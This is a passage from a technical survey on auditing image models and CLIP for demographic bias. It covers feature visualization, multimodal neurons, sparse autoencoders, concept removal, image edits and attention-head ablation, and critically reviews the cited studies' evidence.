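For a photograph, the first term is zero and $A = F$. During feature visualization, the second term is zero and $A = D$. The unit detects feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues used variants of this circuit to make the units of the last layer display any pattern they liked, including the Mona Lisa. When they manipulated the whole layer, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A different technique made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical, with no loss of accuracy. A company could in principle use such methods to hide a skewed face unit from an outside auditor, though Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether this will become a realistic threat.

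They also checked an unmanipulated InceptionV1. Each unit in its last layer stands for a known class, so they could compare a class's synthesized picture with photographs of the same class. They measured how similar the activations were in every layer, on a scale where 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of one class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthesized pictures scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and higher after that.

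Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That seems slightly too strong, since the synthesized images' odd colours and textures could account for the difference in early layers. But the scores stay low in middle layers that detect parts of objects, where a good visualization of a cat should resemble a real cat. The check covers only one visualization method and the class units of one network, so an auditor would have to repeat it for her own method and network.

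Their paper also proves a limit on what anyone can infer from such pictures. Suppose a user sees the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest possible activations, knows both values, and wants to predict the unit's activation for other images. For any rule she uses, some unit fits the same evidence but gives her a largest error of at least half the unit's range. Always guessing the midpoint of the two values would do as well in the worst case. This holds for neural networks in general, including trained ones, unless she knows more about the unit.

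Two units can have identical synthesized images but respond differently to other inputs. Suppose one input measures how much hair is visible and another how light the skin is, both from 0 to 1. One unit computes $0.9 \times \text{hair} + 0.1 \times \text{lightness}$, and another computes $0.1 \times \text{hair} + 0.9 \times \text{lightness}$. Both reach their maximum of 1 for a full head of hair on the lightest skin and their minimum of 0 for no hair on the darkest skin, so the images synthesized to maximize or minimize them are identical. But for a full head of hair on the darkest skin, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1.

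The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees. It covers every possible arrangement of pixels, not just photographs, and assumes the user has only the two extreme images. It therefore doesn't show that pictures of trained units usually mislead people, and it doesn't apply to an auditor who also measures the unit's response to real faces. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it.

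### What people can predict from the pictures

Synthesized images help people predict what will activate a unit, but real images help more. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants reference images for a channel of InceptionV1, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthesized references and 92% with real ones, compared with 50% for guessing. With a single reference image, accuracy fell to 65% and 73%, respectively. Experts did no better than lay people.

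These figures are close to a best case, because one of the two photographs always came from the top of the channel's range and the other from the bottom. The task also favours real references over synthesized ones. If a unit responds to grass and the references show cows in a field, a participant who thinks the unit responds to cows will often still choose the correct photograph. *Exemplary Natural Images* cannot distinguish these correct answers from those of participants who understood the unit.

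*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) uses a stricter test, in which people judge which of two altered images activates a unit more. Geirhos and colleagues cite it among several studies in which people often struggled to make sense of visualizations. An auditor could adapt the task by showing colleagues the pictures for a supposed hair unit and asking whether removing the hair or darkening the skin would change its activation more. If they can't predict the result, they haven't learned from the pictures what the unit detects.

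### Demographic neurons in CLIP

The best-known search for demographic concepts in single units is *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, by Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021). They studied the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models, mainly RN50-x4. For each neuron, they looked at synthesized images, the real images that activate it most, and the English words that activate it most when printed as images. In a sample of 50 neurons, they could interpret 76%, found that 18% mixed several concepts, and could not make sense of the remaining 6%.

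Goh and colleagues found neurons for gender, age, particular religions and facial features such as moustaches. Ethnicity tends to appear in region neurons, which respond to a region's place names, buildings and clothing, and to faces of its most common ethnicity. Many also respond to the region's location on an unlabelled world map. They estimate that about 4% of the neurons are regional and only about 4% of those concern Africa.

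Some neurons combine a group with a hostile stereotype. One responds to printed words such as "terrorism" and "attack", and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". An illegal immigration neuron also responds to Latin America. To see whether the terrorism link extended beyond one neuron, Goh and colleagues compared the whole layer's activations for printed words, after subtracting the average over 10,000 words. "Muslims" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with "Terrorist", the highest of any word that doesn't contain "terror". This is good evidence of an association in the model, but because it comes from images of words, it doesn't show how often CLIP would match a photograph of a Muslim to a label about terrorism.

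Goh and colleagues also traced which image neurons contribute to sentences about feelings. "I feel pressured" drew on a neuron for Asian culture, and "I feel confident" on one for being overweight. To check the method, they raised the activation of the leading neuron for each feeling on a blank image and confirmed that the score for the matching word rose. The leading neuron wasn't necessarily the demographic one, so this check supports the method more than the individual associations. They stress that having a neuron for a sensitive topic doesn't make a model prejudiced. A neuron for hate speech, for instance, might help match a hateful image with a caption that rejects it.

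Their most useful result for an auditor comes from a neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". They divided its activation range into equal bands, sampled images from each band and labelled more than 400 without knowing the activations. The strongest activations came mostly from flags, country names and other national symbols. At mid-range activations, which are far more common, the neuron responded mainly to people's ethnicity. Someone who looked only at the top images would have called it a neuron for national symbols and missed its response to Black people's faces.

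Sampling by activation still measures precision, not recall. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on 200 images in a collection, and 190 of them show coily hair. Its precision is 95%. But if the collection has 10,000 images of coily hair, the neuron misses 98% of them, and an auditor can't tell this from the strong activations alone. To measure recall, the auditor has to start from images of coily hair and record the activations. Goh and colleagues did something similar for a Donald Trump neuron. The few images about Black and gay rights in their sample had strongly negative activations, so they collected ten new images for each topic from a search engine, and those did too.

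The face pictures in Goh and colleagues' article also depend on a prior. To get faces instead of flags or words, they trained a linear probe to recognise faces and used it to steer the optimization. The probe's training faces came from FairFace and FFHQ, so the skin and hair in the pictures may partly reflect those two datasets. Interpreting the pictures also depends on the viewer's knowledge. Goh and colleagues had to look up "Imbewu", a word in the picture for a South African neuron, to learn that it was a television drama. They also admit they lacked the cultural knowledge to appreciate the differences between the model's Africa neurons.

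### Testing a hair unit

To test a suspected hair unit, an auditor can start by synthesizing several images for it, using different regularizers and starting points. She can then compare them with the images that activate the unit most in a collection with balanced skin tones and hair textures. If nearly all of these images show long, straight hair on light skin, she has two hypotheses, that the unit responds to straight hair and that it responds to light skin.

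Next, she runs a large and varied collection of images through the network, divides the unit's activation range into bands, and draws the same number of images from each. Someone else labels these images for texture, length, skin tone, gender and background without seeing the activations. This may reveal a second concept in the middle of the range, as with the Ghana neuron, or show that the unit responds to scarves and fur as well as hair.

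The pictures and the bands give her hypotheses, and she needs new images to test them. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) proposes a similar order for interpreting neurons in general: form a hypothesis about the concept, construct images from it and see whether the neuron's activation changes as expected. For hair, the auditor can use a balanced set of probe images. In an invented example, the average activations might be:

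| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Straight hair | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Coily hair | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Shaved head | 0.3 | 0.2 |

These results would confirm the suspicion about texture and count against the one about skin tone, although the same pictures had suggested both. The auditor can then calculate the unit's coverage and edit the hair in some photographs to check whether the hair itself causes the difference.

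A skewed unit doesn't necessarily mean a skewed model, since another unit may respond to coily hair. The auditor should record how every unit in the layer responds to the same images and test whether a combination of units detects all the textures equally well. If it does, the original unit is a straight-hair detector that was mislabeled as the model's hair unit.

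## Finding demographic features with sparse autoencoders

TCAV tests only the concepts an auditor has thought of, so an auditor who tests gender, skin tone and hair will miss that a classifier treats a headscarf as evidence against "doctor". Reading single units works badly when a model spreads a concept over many of them. *Position* (2025) argues for using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to discover concepts that nobody has named yet. An SAE is a second network that represents a layer's activations with a few active features out of many.

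### How an autoencoder learns features

The auditor runs many images through the vision model and saves one layer's activations $h$. The SAE's encoder turns them into feature activations $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the original activations:

$$z = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

There are usually more features than units, often many times more. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the layer, so the decoder is adding up directions. Training minimizes

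$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that increases the loss when many features are active at once. Without the penalty, the SAE could rebuild each image from hundreds of features, and any one of them would be unlikely to match a concept. Another common design, TopK, replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps only the $K$ largest feature activations for each image.

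Training a sparse autoencoder uses no concept labels, but it favours features that reduce error on many images. Suppose a feature for coily hair would lower the squared error by 4 on images that show coily hair, and a feature for blurred backgrounds would lower it by 0.2 on images that have one. If 1% of the autoencoder's training images show coily hair and half have blurred backgrounds, the average reductions are 0.04 and 0.10. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, an autoencoder with room for one more feature would learn the one for blurred backgrounds. If 10% of the images showed coily hair, the average reduction for that feature would be 0.4 and the autoencoder would learn it instead, even though the vision model is the same.

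The auditor labels the features afterwards, for instance by looking at the images that activate each one most. Tools such as CLIP-Dissect automate this by picking the best match from a list of words. They rely on a model that relates images and text, so that model's biases can affect the labels. For example, if the model matches White faces to "person", the tool might label a feature for White faces "person".

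Auditors also need to check a feature's label by changing the feature and measuring the effect. *SCOUT* (2026) does this with an SAE trained on templates, the lists of numbers that face-recognition systems compute from faces. It links features to attributes, then changes one feature at a time and uses another model to turn the altered template back into a face. A label may also stop fitting its feature when developers retrain the model. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) builds sparse features into CLIP from the start and follows them through training. One feature began as "goatee", then responded to Ryan Gosling and later to David Beckham.

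### How DeBiasLens selects features

In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) applied SAEs to demographic skew in CLIP. Their method, DeBiasLens, attaches an SAE to the last layer of the image encoder, the text encoder or both. They trained the main image SAE on FairFace photographs and the main text SAE on the captions of Cocogender, a collection of 12,454 images.

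The SAEs learn without demographic labels, but An and colleagues need labels to find the relevant features. A feature $j$ passes for group $g$ if it is active on at least a share $\tau$ of the group's $S_g$ images:

$$\frac{1}{S_g}\sum_{x \in g} \mathbf{1}[z_j(x) \neq 0] \;\geq\; \tau.$$

They set the threshold $\tau$ to 0.9 and discard any feature that also passes it for another group, such as another age band. For each group, they then choose the remaining feature with the highest average activation in that group.

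This rule is loose enough that a feature active for 91% of women and 89% of men would count as specific to women. The ranking doesn't fix this, because it ignores how strongly the feature responds to men. An auditor could require a minimum difference between the groups.

To test the chosen features, An and colleagues set them to zero, decode the result and blend it with the original activations:

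$$h' = \alpha \hat{h} + (1 - \alpha)h.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the reconstruction fully replaces CLIP's own activations. Their usual setting is 0.6.

### What Max Skew measures

The main test is image search. CLIP ranks about 10,000 FairFace photographs by their similarity to a neutral sentence, such as one about an occupation, and Max Skew compares the demographic mix of the top 1,000 with an even one. In its standard form, multiplied by 100 as An and colleagues do, it is

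$$\text{Max Skew} = 100 \times \max_g \; \ln\frac{p_g}{q_g},$$

where $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the retrieved images and $q_g$ is its target share. If 60% of the results are men and the target is 50%, the score is $100 \ln(0.6/0.5) \approx 18$. A perfectly balanced result scores 0.

The score also depends on which photographs are available. About 31% of the people in this test set are in their twenties, so if the target is equal shares, a random draw would score about 80 with seven age groups and over 100 with nine. A high age score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that CLIP prefers an age group, but it still makes sense to compare two interventions on the same photographs.

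### The random-feature controls

An and colleagues also switched off randomly chosen features. With full replacement of the image encoder's output, the scores were:

| Features switched off | Gender skew | Age skew | Racial skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.6 | 90.1 | 57.6 |
| Gender | 10.5 | 89.9 | 56.8 |
| Age | 9.2 | 72.7 | 63.0 |
| Race | 11.3 | 87.8 | 43.5 |

Switching off the race and age features reduced skew on their own attributes much more than switching off random features did, but this was not true of the gender features. Unmodified CLIP had a gender skew of 18.8. Switching off the gender features lowered it by 8.3 points, and switching off random features lowered it by 8.2. Most of the reduction in gender skew must therefore have come from replacing CLIP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction.

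A likely reason is that the reconstruction made CLIP worse at telling images apart. On ImageNette, a test with ten easily distinguished types of object, its accuracy fell from 99.5% to 59.1%. Half the people in the face search were women, so any damage that makes the ranking more random will bring the results closer to an even split. A gender score can therefore improve even if the intervention changes nothing specific to gender.

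At $\alpha = 0.6$, object accuracy was still 97.5%. The age features lowered age skew to 83.2, against 95.8 for random features, and the race features lowered racial skew to 55.8, against 61.0. Gender skew was 13.9 with the gender features and 14.1 with random ones. So the evidence for useful age and race features doesn't depend on a severe loss of object accuracy, but the evidence for useful gender features in the image encoder is very weak.

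The features weren't fully separate either. Switching off the age features reduced gender skew more than switching off the gender features did, but it also increased racial skew. An and colleagues found that 10 of the 25 age features leaned towards one gender. They attribute this partly to FairFace having uneven numbers of men and women within age bands.

Gender also remained easy to predict from the activations. A classifier predicted it with 95.9% accuracy from CLIP's original output and 92.7% from the reconstruction. For race, accuracy fell further, from 71.0% to 62.6%. An and colleagues argue mathematically that no single linear direction can consistently separate the groups after reconstruction. This is hard to accept for gender given the 92.7% accuracy, at least if their classifier was linear.

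The text encoder gave better results. At $\alpha = 0.6$, gender skew fell from 16.7 to 7.1 while object accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.5%, and the gender features had almost no effect on other attributes. But these results concern how CLIP encodes the query, so we can learn little from them about its visual concept of a woman.

The method was also applied to InternVL2-8B, a VLM, using questions about pairs of people for which the right answer is "cannot be determined". With full replacement, switching off gender features raised accuracy from 83.83% to 87.87% on gender questions and from 43.11% to 48.51% on age questions. The reported scores for switching off age features are identical. Unless this is a copying error, it made no difference which set of features was switched off.

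### When the autoencoder merges two concepts

An and colleagues also trained SAEs on other datasets. One feature from an SAE trained on CelebA's 202,599 portraits combined "female" with a hairstyle. Another, from a text SAE trained on the biographies in Bias in Bios, combined "male" with "practice". In contrast, the FairFace features they selected mostly matched only demographic attributes.

The sparsity penalty can produce such mixtures even if CLIP represents the two concepts separately. Suppose CLIP represents "female" and "long hair" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and a photograph has an activation of 1 on each. If an SAE has a feature for each concept, the penalty is $2\lambda$. A single feature halfway between them can reconstruct the same photograph with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. If nearly all the women in the training images have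 long hair and very few of the men do, the merged feature lowers the penalty and makes few errors.

The CelebA feature is therefore poor evidence that CLIP confuses women with a hairstyle. An auditor should balance the SAE's training images as carefully as the examples for a CAV. Balancing is a limited remedy, though. FairFace has no hair labels, so its curators could not have balanced hair on purpose. An et al. also warn that FairFace may underrepresent subtle or culturally specific forms of bias.

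When the FairFace features were tested on two other collections, PATA and PAIRS, average gender skew fell from 18.2 to 12.1. This is evidence that the features aren't specific to FairFace. But the baseline was unmodified CLIP, so the autoencoder's reconstruction may again account for much of the drop.

### Discovery by matrix factorization

An older way of finding concepts without labels is non-negative matrix factorization. If each row of a table $A$ holds the activations for one image patch, the method looks for two smaller tables with no negative entries such that

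$$A \approx U W^{\top}.$$

The columns of $W$ are concepts, and each row of $U$ records how much of each concept a patch contains. Because no entry in either matrix can be negative, the method builds a patch only by adding concepts.

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) used this to search for shortcuts in image classifiers. They extracted ten concepts per class from patches of images that the classifier had assigned to the class. To rank the concepts, they moved the activations of misclassified images one step in the direction that reduces the error. If the classifier labels a short-haired blond man "not blond" and the corrective step activates a concept for long hair, the classifier probably uses long hair as evidence of blondness. A concept gets a high bias score if these steps regularly add it to images wrongly excluded from the class and remove it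 from images wrongly included.

The method needs correct class labels but no demographic labels. In a classifier trained to detect blond hair on CelebA, where blond hair correlates with gender, one suspicious concept for "blond" was about hair, but its patches suggested shape and length rather than colour. The flagged concepts correlated only weakly with the gender labels, averaging 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match. An auditor who had tested only "female" could have missed the more specific problem.

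Vitry and colleagues then removed the flagged concepts. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, compared with 45.4% after removing the same number of random concepts. But the random result had a standard error of 17.9 points, so we can't conclude from this comparison that the choice of concepts mattered. The evidence is better for a classifier of land and water birds that relied on the background. Removing the flagged concepts raised accuracy on its worst-served group from 45.9% to 63.8%, compared with 43.7% (standard error 8.5 points) after random removal.

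Ten concepts per class are much easier to inspect than thousands of SAE features, and the ranking connects them to mistakes. The method needs enough mistakes to work with, though, and small patches suit hair better than gender, which Vitry and colleagues describe as spread over the whole face.

### Gender features in image generators

Yasser and colleagues cite earlier work that used SAEs to find and alter bias features inside an image generator. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, instead worked on Stable Diffusion's text encoder. They trained an SAE on 257,478 short biographies from Bias in Bios. For each of 28 professions, they averaged the feature activations over men's biographies and subtracted the average over women's. To reduce bias, they shifted a prompt's encoding slightly in the direction opposite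 to this difference.

The search isn't unsupervised, since it uses gender labels to build each direction. The SAE may not contribute much either. Its decoder is linear, so decoding the difference between the averages gives

$$W_{\text{dec}}(\bar{z}_{\text{men}} - \bar{z}_{\text{women}}) = \bar{\hat{h}}_{\text{men}} - \bar{\hat{h}}_{\text{women}}.$$

This is Pahde and colleagues' pattern-based CAV, calculated on reconstructed activations. Comparing it with the difference between the averages of the original activations would show whether the SAE adds anything.

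Wu and colleagues generated ten pictures of "a person" in each of 83 professions and measured the average share of the more common gender. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this share fell from 85.18% to 83.49%, a difference of about 14 pictures out of 830. A generator that chose gender by coin toss would score about 62%, because ten tosses rarely split evenly. Without a random direction for comparison, it's hard to tell such a small change from chance. In SDXL, a newer version, the share fell more, by over 6%, but the Inception Score, a measure of image quality, also fell from 13.79 to 10.25.

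### Missed and split features

An SAE can lack a feature for a concept that the model encodes. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 65,536 features on CLIP and used CLIP-Dissect to name them. The names covered 96% of a list of 1,197 visual concepts, but only 55% and 73% of two longer lists related to ImageNet, the dataset the SAE was trained on. Some gaps may come from the naming, since each feature gets one label, and a feature that fits "curly" almost as well as "wavy" would be named only "wavy". Still, an auditor who finds no feature for braids should try a CAV next.

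Kulkarni and colleagues also set each feature to a fixed value in LLaVA, a VLM built on CLIP, and checked whether LLaVA's answer matched the feature's name. Only 19% of the features were above average both in how well their names fitted and in how well they steered the answer, compared with about 17% if the two properties were unrelated. An auditor can therefore infer almost nothing from a convincing name about whether the feature can control the output.

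Other failures can look like demographic skew. In feature splitting, one concept is divided among several features. In absorption, a general feature stops responding to some cases because a more specialized feature covers them. Suppose an SAE has a general hair feature that fires on 95% of straight-haired people and 10% of coily-haired people, and another feature that fires only on coily hair. If 90% of coily-haired people activate at least one of the two features, the SAE covers both textures almost equally, even though the general feature alone looks like strong evidence of a narrow default.

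Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, measured how much such combinations help. For each labelled bird attribute or everyday object, they chose the best single feature, then added up to two others that caught examples it had missed. The combinations consistently matched the labels better than single features did, but much less well than a linear probe, so the SAEs had failed to isolate much of the information in the activations.

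Klotz and colleagues also edited photographs to change one thing, such as a bird's breast from solid to spotted, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off accordingly. Adding more features to an SAE often improved its match with the labels but made it respond less reliably to the edits. They recommend moderate sizes of hundreds or a few thousand features. An existing measure of how consistent a feature's top images are scored trained SAEs, untrained SAEs and random activations about the same. So if a feature's top images all show similar faces, that is weak evidence that the feature means anything. They didn't test demographic concepts, but an auditor could repeat the experiment by editing hair in photographs of people.

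### Unstable features

Retraining an SAE on the same activations from a different random start can produce different features. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tested this on DINOv2 by pairing each run's features with their closest counterparts in another run. The average cosine similarity was only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical sets. Older methods, including variants of matrix factorization, were more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of features recurred between runs on a language model. They regard an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as the definitive list of what the model uses.

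Fel and colleagues proposed a remedy that restricts each feature's direction to a blend of representative data points. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) dispute that this restriction makes the method stable, noting that all the runs began with the same directions. In their test on DINOv2, the distance between runs (0 means perfect agreement) was 0.433 for ordinary SAEs with random starts, 0.243 for restricted SAEs, and 0.068 for ordinary SAEs with a shared start. The test used only pictures of rabbits, but it shows that agreement between runs is weak evidence of stability when they start from the same directions.

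Instability may matter less for groups of features than for single ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and make predictions. The unstable ones often divide up the same small set of directions differently in each run. One SAE might have a single feature for coily hair while another has three overlapping ones. An auditor should therefore train several SAEs from independent random starts, find the combination of features in each that best detects coily hair, and compare their accuracy on the same held-out photographs.

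## Testing whether the model uses what it encodes

An auditor who finds a reliable direction or feature for gender still doesn't know whether the model's answers depend on it. Suppose a layer encodes only whether a person is wearing scrubs, and 60% of the women and 20% of the men in the auditor's photographs wear them. If the groups are the same size, a probe that guesses "woman" for everyone in scrubs and "man" for everyone else will be right 70% of the time, although nothing in the layer represents gender. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that the features a task requires often correlate with group membership, so a model can reveal someone's group without using it as a shortcut.

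*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) examines a network that detects diseases in chest X-rays. The network's activations differ clearly by patient sex along their main direction of variation, and by race along the third and fourth. Yet plots of its disease scores show no obvious pattern by sex or race. This suggests that the network hardly uses either, though a small effect could easily be missed in a plot.

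A model may still encode an attribute that a linear probe fails to detect. *FairSplit* (2026) divides a model's representation into a part that carries a sensitive attribute and a part that is supposed to be fair. On CLIP features, a linear probe predicted the attribute from the fair part with only 50% to 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, but a small neural network still recovered it in every setting. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) reports a similar pattern for race, which a neural network could recover in some models where a linear probe could not.

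Equal outcomes across groups can also hide a model's use of a demographic attribute. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes a hypothetical bank that uses postcodes as a stand-in for race when it offers loans. To hide this, the bank also makes offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan. Loan offers are then no longer associated with race, but the bank still bases its decisions on a proxy for race.

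### Four kinds of test

The table lists four tests of use, from the weakest evidence about the model's internal concepts to the strongest.

| Test | What the auditor does | What a positive result supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region attribution | Estimates how much each part of the face affects the output | Something in that region matters | It doesn't identify what matters there |
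| Edited images | Changes the skin or hair in a photograph | The edit affects the output | The edit may have changed something else |
| Removing a direction | Subtracts a concept's direction from the activations | The output depends on that direction | The direction may include a related concept |
| Ablation with matched controls | Switches off a component and compares it with random ones | The output depends on that component in particular | The component may have several functions |

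A good image edit is the most direct way to test whether a different hairstyle would change someone's label, but it doesn't show which part of the model is responsible.

### Region attribution for hair and skin

In *FaceX*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) calculated heatmaps of the pixels that most influence a face classifier and averaged them within 19 regions, including hair, skin and lips. To test the method, they trained classifiers on photographs with a planted bias. In one set, 99% of the women wore lipstick and 99% of the men didn't. The region with the planted cue ranked between second and third on average. Lips ranked first when the cue for gender was lipstick, hair third when it was blond hair, and glasses sixth when it was eyeglasses. A low rank isn't necessarily an error in the method, because the classifier may not rely on the planted cue.

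The ranking also depends on how the method handles region size. Sarridis and colleagues divide by a region's area, so a strong response to the hairline alone would be diluted by the rest of the hair. This may partly explain why hair ranked only 18th for a gender classifier trained on ordinary CelebA portraits.

*Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) instead found that hair and skin dominate the attribution. The researchers had image generators from OpenAI and Google make synthetic faces look "gay" or "straight", then trained their own classifier to tell the two groups apart. Hair received about 49% of the attribution on female-presenting faces and 22% to 27% on male-presenting ones. These shares appear to be totals over each region, which favours hair and skin because they cover most of a portrait. The shares also describe only the classifier, not the image generators.

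A firmer test is to cover a region of the image and run the model again. In the doctoral thesis *Faces in the Machine*, Doh masks the same facial feature in two photographs and measures how much a face-verification model's similarity score changes. The masks cover only the face, so this method can't show whether the model uses hair.

### Changing skin tone and removing hair

Gender Shades found that commercial gender classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women, but these women also differed from the other groups in hair, facial structure and perhaps makeup. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) tried to separate these possible causes. The team, from IBM, tested the company's Watson classifier on 1,204 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Watson correctly classified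 82.5% of dark-skinned women, 98.5% of light-skinned women and over 99% of men in both skin-tone groups.

Muthukumar and colleagues then changed only the brightness of the skin. Watson gives each face a score from 0 (female) to 1 (male). When they lightened the dark-skinned women with the simpler of two methods, 86.6% of the scores changed by no more than 0.1. With the more realistic method, 76.6% did. Lightening corrected the classification of only 5 of the 212 women with the simple method and 9 with the realistic one. Darkening the light-skinned women had even less effect. They conclude that skin tone alone has a minimal effect.

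That is a little too strong. Nine women are 4.2% of the group, and the gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned women was 16 percentage points. If lightening caused no new mistakes, the realistic edit closed about a quarter of the gap. That method also changed the average score by a small but statistically significant amount. Skin tone clearly wasn't the main cause, but may have been a minor one.

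Hair length looked like a better candidate. Watson was right for 92% of dark-skinned women with long hair but only 75% of those with short hair, and 72% of the dark-skinned women had short hair, compared with 46% of the light-skinned women. With the light-skinned women's mix of hair lengths, the dark-skinned women's accuracy would have been higher by about

$$(0.72 - 0.46) \times (92 - 75) \approx 4.4$$

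percentage points. So hair length could also explain roughly a quarter of the gap, if it was hair length itself that mattered.

To remove hair altogether, Muthukumar and colleagues cropped the portraits to the face. They trained new classifiers on the cropped faces because Watson couldn't be restricted in this way. One classifier was right for 66.3% of dark-skinned women and 80.6% of light-skinned women. Another, built on a newer network, was right for about 82% and 98%. A gap can therefore arise without hair, but Watson may still have used hair.

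They suspected facial structure and makeup instead. On yet another classifier, they looked for the smallest part of a face that still produced the same answer. For women, it was mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks. This test is closer to region attribution than to an edit, so it suggests what Watson might use but doesn't establish it.

Later experiments with edited and synthetic faces make it harder to generalize from the 2018 result. In tests by Thong and colleagues, lighter skin did make Amazon's gender classifier less accurate on men. Smiling shifted CLIP's trait scores for CausalFace's synthetic faces, and Doh found that the attractiveness of generated faces affected the accuracy of gender classifiers. A difference in results between two groups of photographs could therefore come from expression or grooming, even when skin and hair are matched.

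### What an edit can change by accident

The simpler skin edit in the 2018 study adds a fixed amount to the brightness of the image. According to Muthukumar and colleagues, this also lightens the hair and background and erases detail wherever the brightness reaches its limit. The edit doesn't change colour, because the skin in their portraits varied almost entirely in brightness. In photographs with less uniform lighting, a classifier might also respond to how red or yellow the skin is, and this edit wouldn't reveal that.

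Editing hair is harder, and Muthukumar and colleagues didn't attempt it, partly because the generators available in 2018 would have handled the hairstyles of underrepresented groups badly. If a generator's training images show long hair mostly on women in makeup, it may add lipstick when it lengthens someone's hair. The auditor would then measure the combined effect of the hair and the lipstick but attribute it to hair alone.

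She can look for such side effects by asking people who don't know the purpose of the edit to rate the original and edited faces for age, makeup, expression and gender presentation. If lengthening the hair also makes the faces look more made up, she can add the same makeup without changing the hair and see how much of the effect remains. She should also try edits in both directions. If lengthening hair raises the score for "female" but shortening long hair doesn't lower it, the edit itself may be raising the score, rather than the hair length.

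### Removing a direction

Instead of editing the photograph, the auditor can edit the activations. If $v$ is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1, she can remove it from the activations $h$ with

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v.$$

The reading along $v$ is then zero for every image. If the output changes, the model was using something along that direction.

The trouble is that this test inherits any entanglement in the direction. In the earlier hairdresser example, the model used only hair length, but the "female" direction fitted to unmatched photographs was (0.8, 0.6), where the first number is the weight for the hair unit. A long-haired woman has activations (1, 0.6), so her reading is 1.16. Removing the direction gives

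$$h' = (1, 0.6) - 1.16 \times (0.8, 0.6) \approx (0.07, -0.10),$$

and the part of the hairdresser score that comes from hair falls from 3 to about 0.2. The auditor would seem to have proved that the model uses gender, when she had actually removed most of the information about hair.

Removing a direction may also have little effect because the auditor chose the wrong one. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of reducing gender bias in how CLIP recognizes occupations. In the ten occupations with the largest gaps, the smallest model's accuracy differed between genders by an average of 74.0 points. A method that removes directions from the image vector lowered this only to 65.2, while one that adjusts the text vectors lowered it to 36.2. The image method relies on a language model to suggest the harmful directions, and Yeo and colleagues think the language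 model's safeguards stopped it from naming gender.

After removing the concept, the auditor should check that it is gone, using a neural network as well as a linear probe. Parikh and colleagues found that even their most effective removal method left traces in all seven of their prediction tasks.

If removal does change the output, the model was using the information, but not necessarily unfairly. Suppose a disease affects 30% of one group and 10% of another. A model with no information about the group, even indirectly, must flag the same share of both. If $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the true rates and $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the shares of each group that the model gets wrong, then

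$$e_0 + e_1 \geq |\pi_0 - \pi_1|,$$

so here the two error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points.

Parikh and colleagues tested this on five tables of personal data and two chest X-ray tasks, after making the groups' true rates more unequal. Removing group information widened the gap in error rates on four of the five tables, in one case from 0.05 to 0.31. But the gap narrowed on the fifth table and halved or nearly halved on both X-ray tasks, although the predicted risks became less accurate for at least one group. Their warning that removal can create new bias therefore has less support for images than their title suggests.

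### Ranking and switching off heads in CLIP

In work on demographic bias, the most detailed test of whether a model uses what it encodes is the March 2026 audit by Yasser and colleagues. They used a CLIP image encoder, which has 24 layers of 16 attention heads each, to assign 25,416 FACET photographs to 42 occupations. CLIP's final image vector is a sum of contributions from its heads and other components, so an auditor can replace one head's contribution without changing the others.

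To find suspects, they encoded five phrases for each occupation and each demographic group, such as "Woman" and "Feminine face", and averaged them into one vector. For every head and occupation, they also averaged the head's contributions over all photographs of that occupation and compared the result with the text vectors. A head became a suspect if, for at least one occupation, it met two conditions:

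- its average was clearly closer in size of similarity to one gender's vector than to the next, so it didn't respond to all of them alike
- its similarity to the occupation's own vector wasn't negligible

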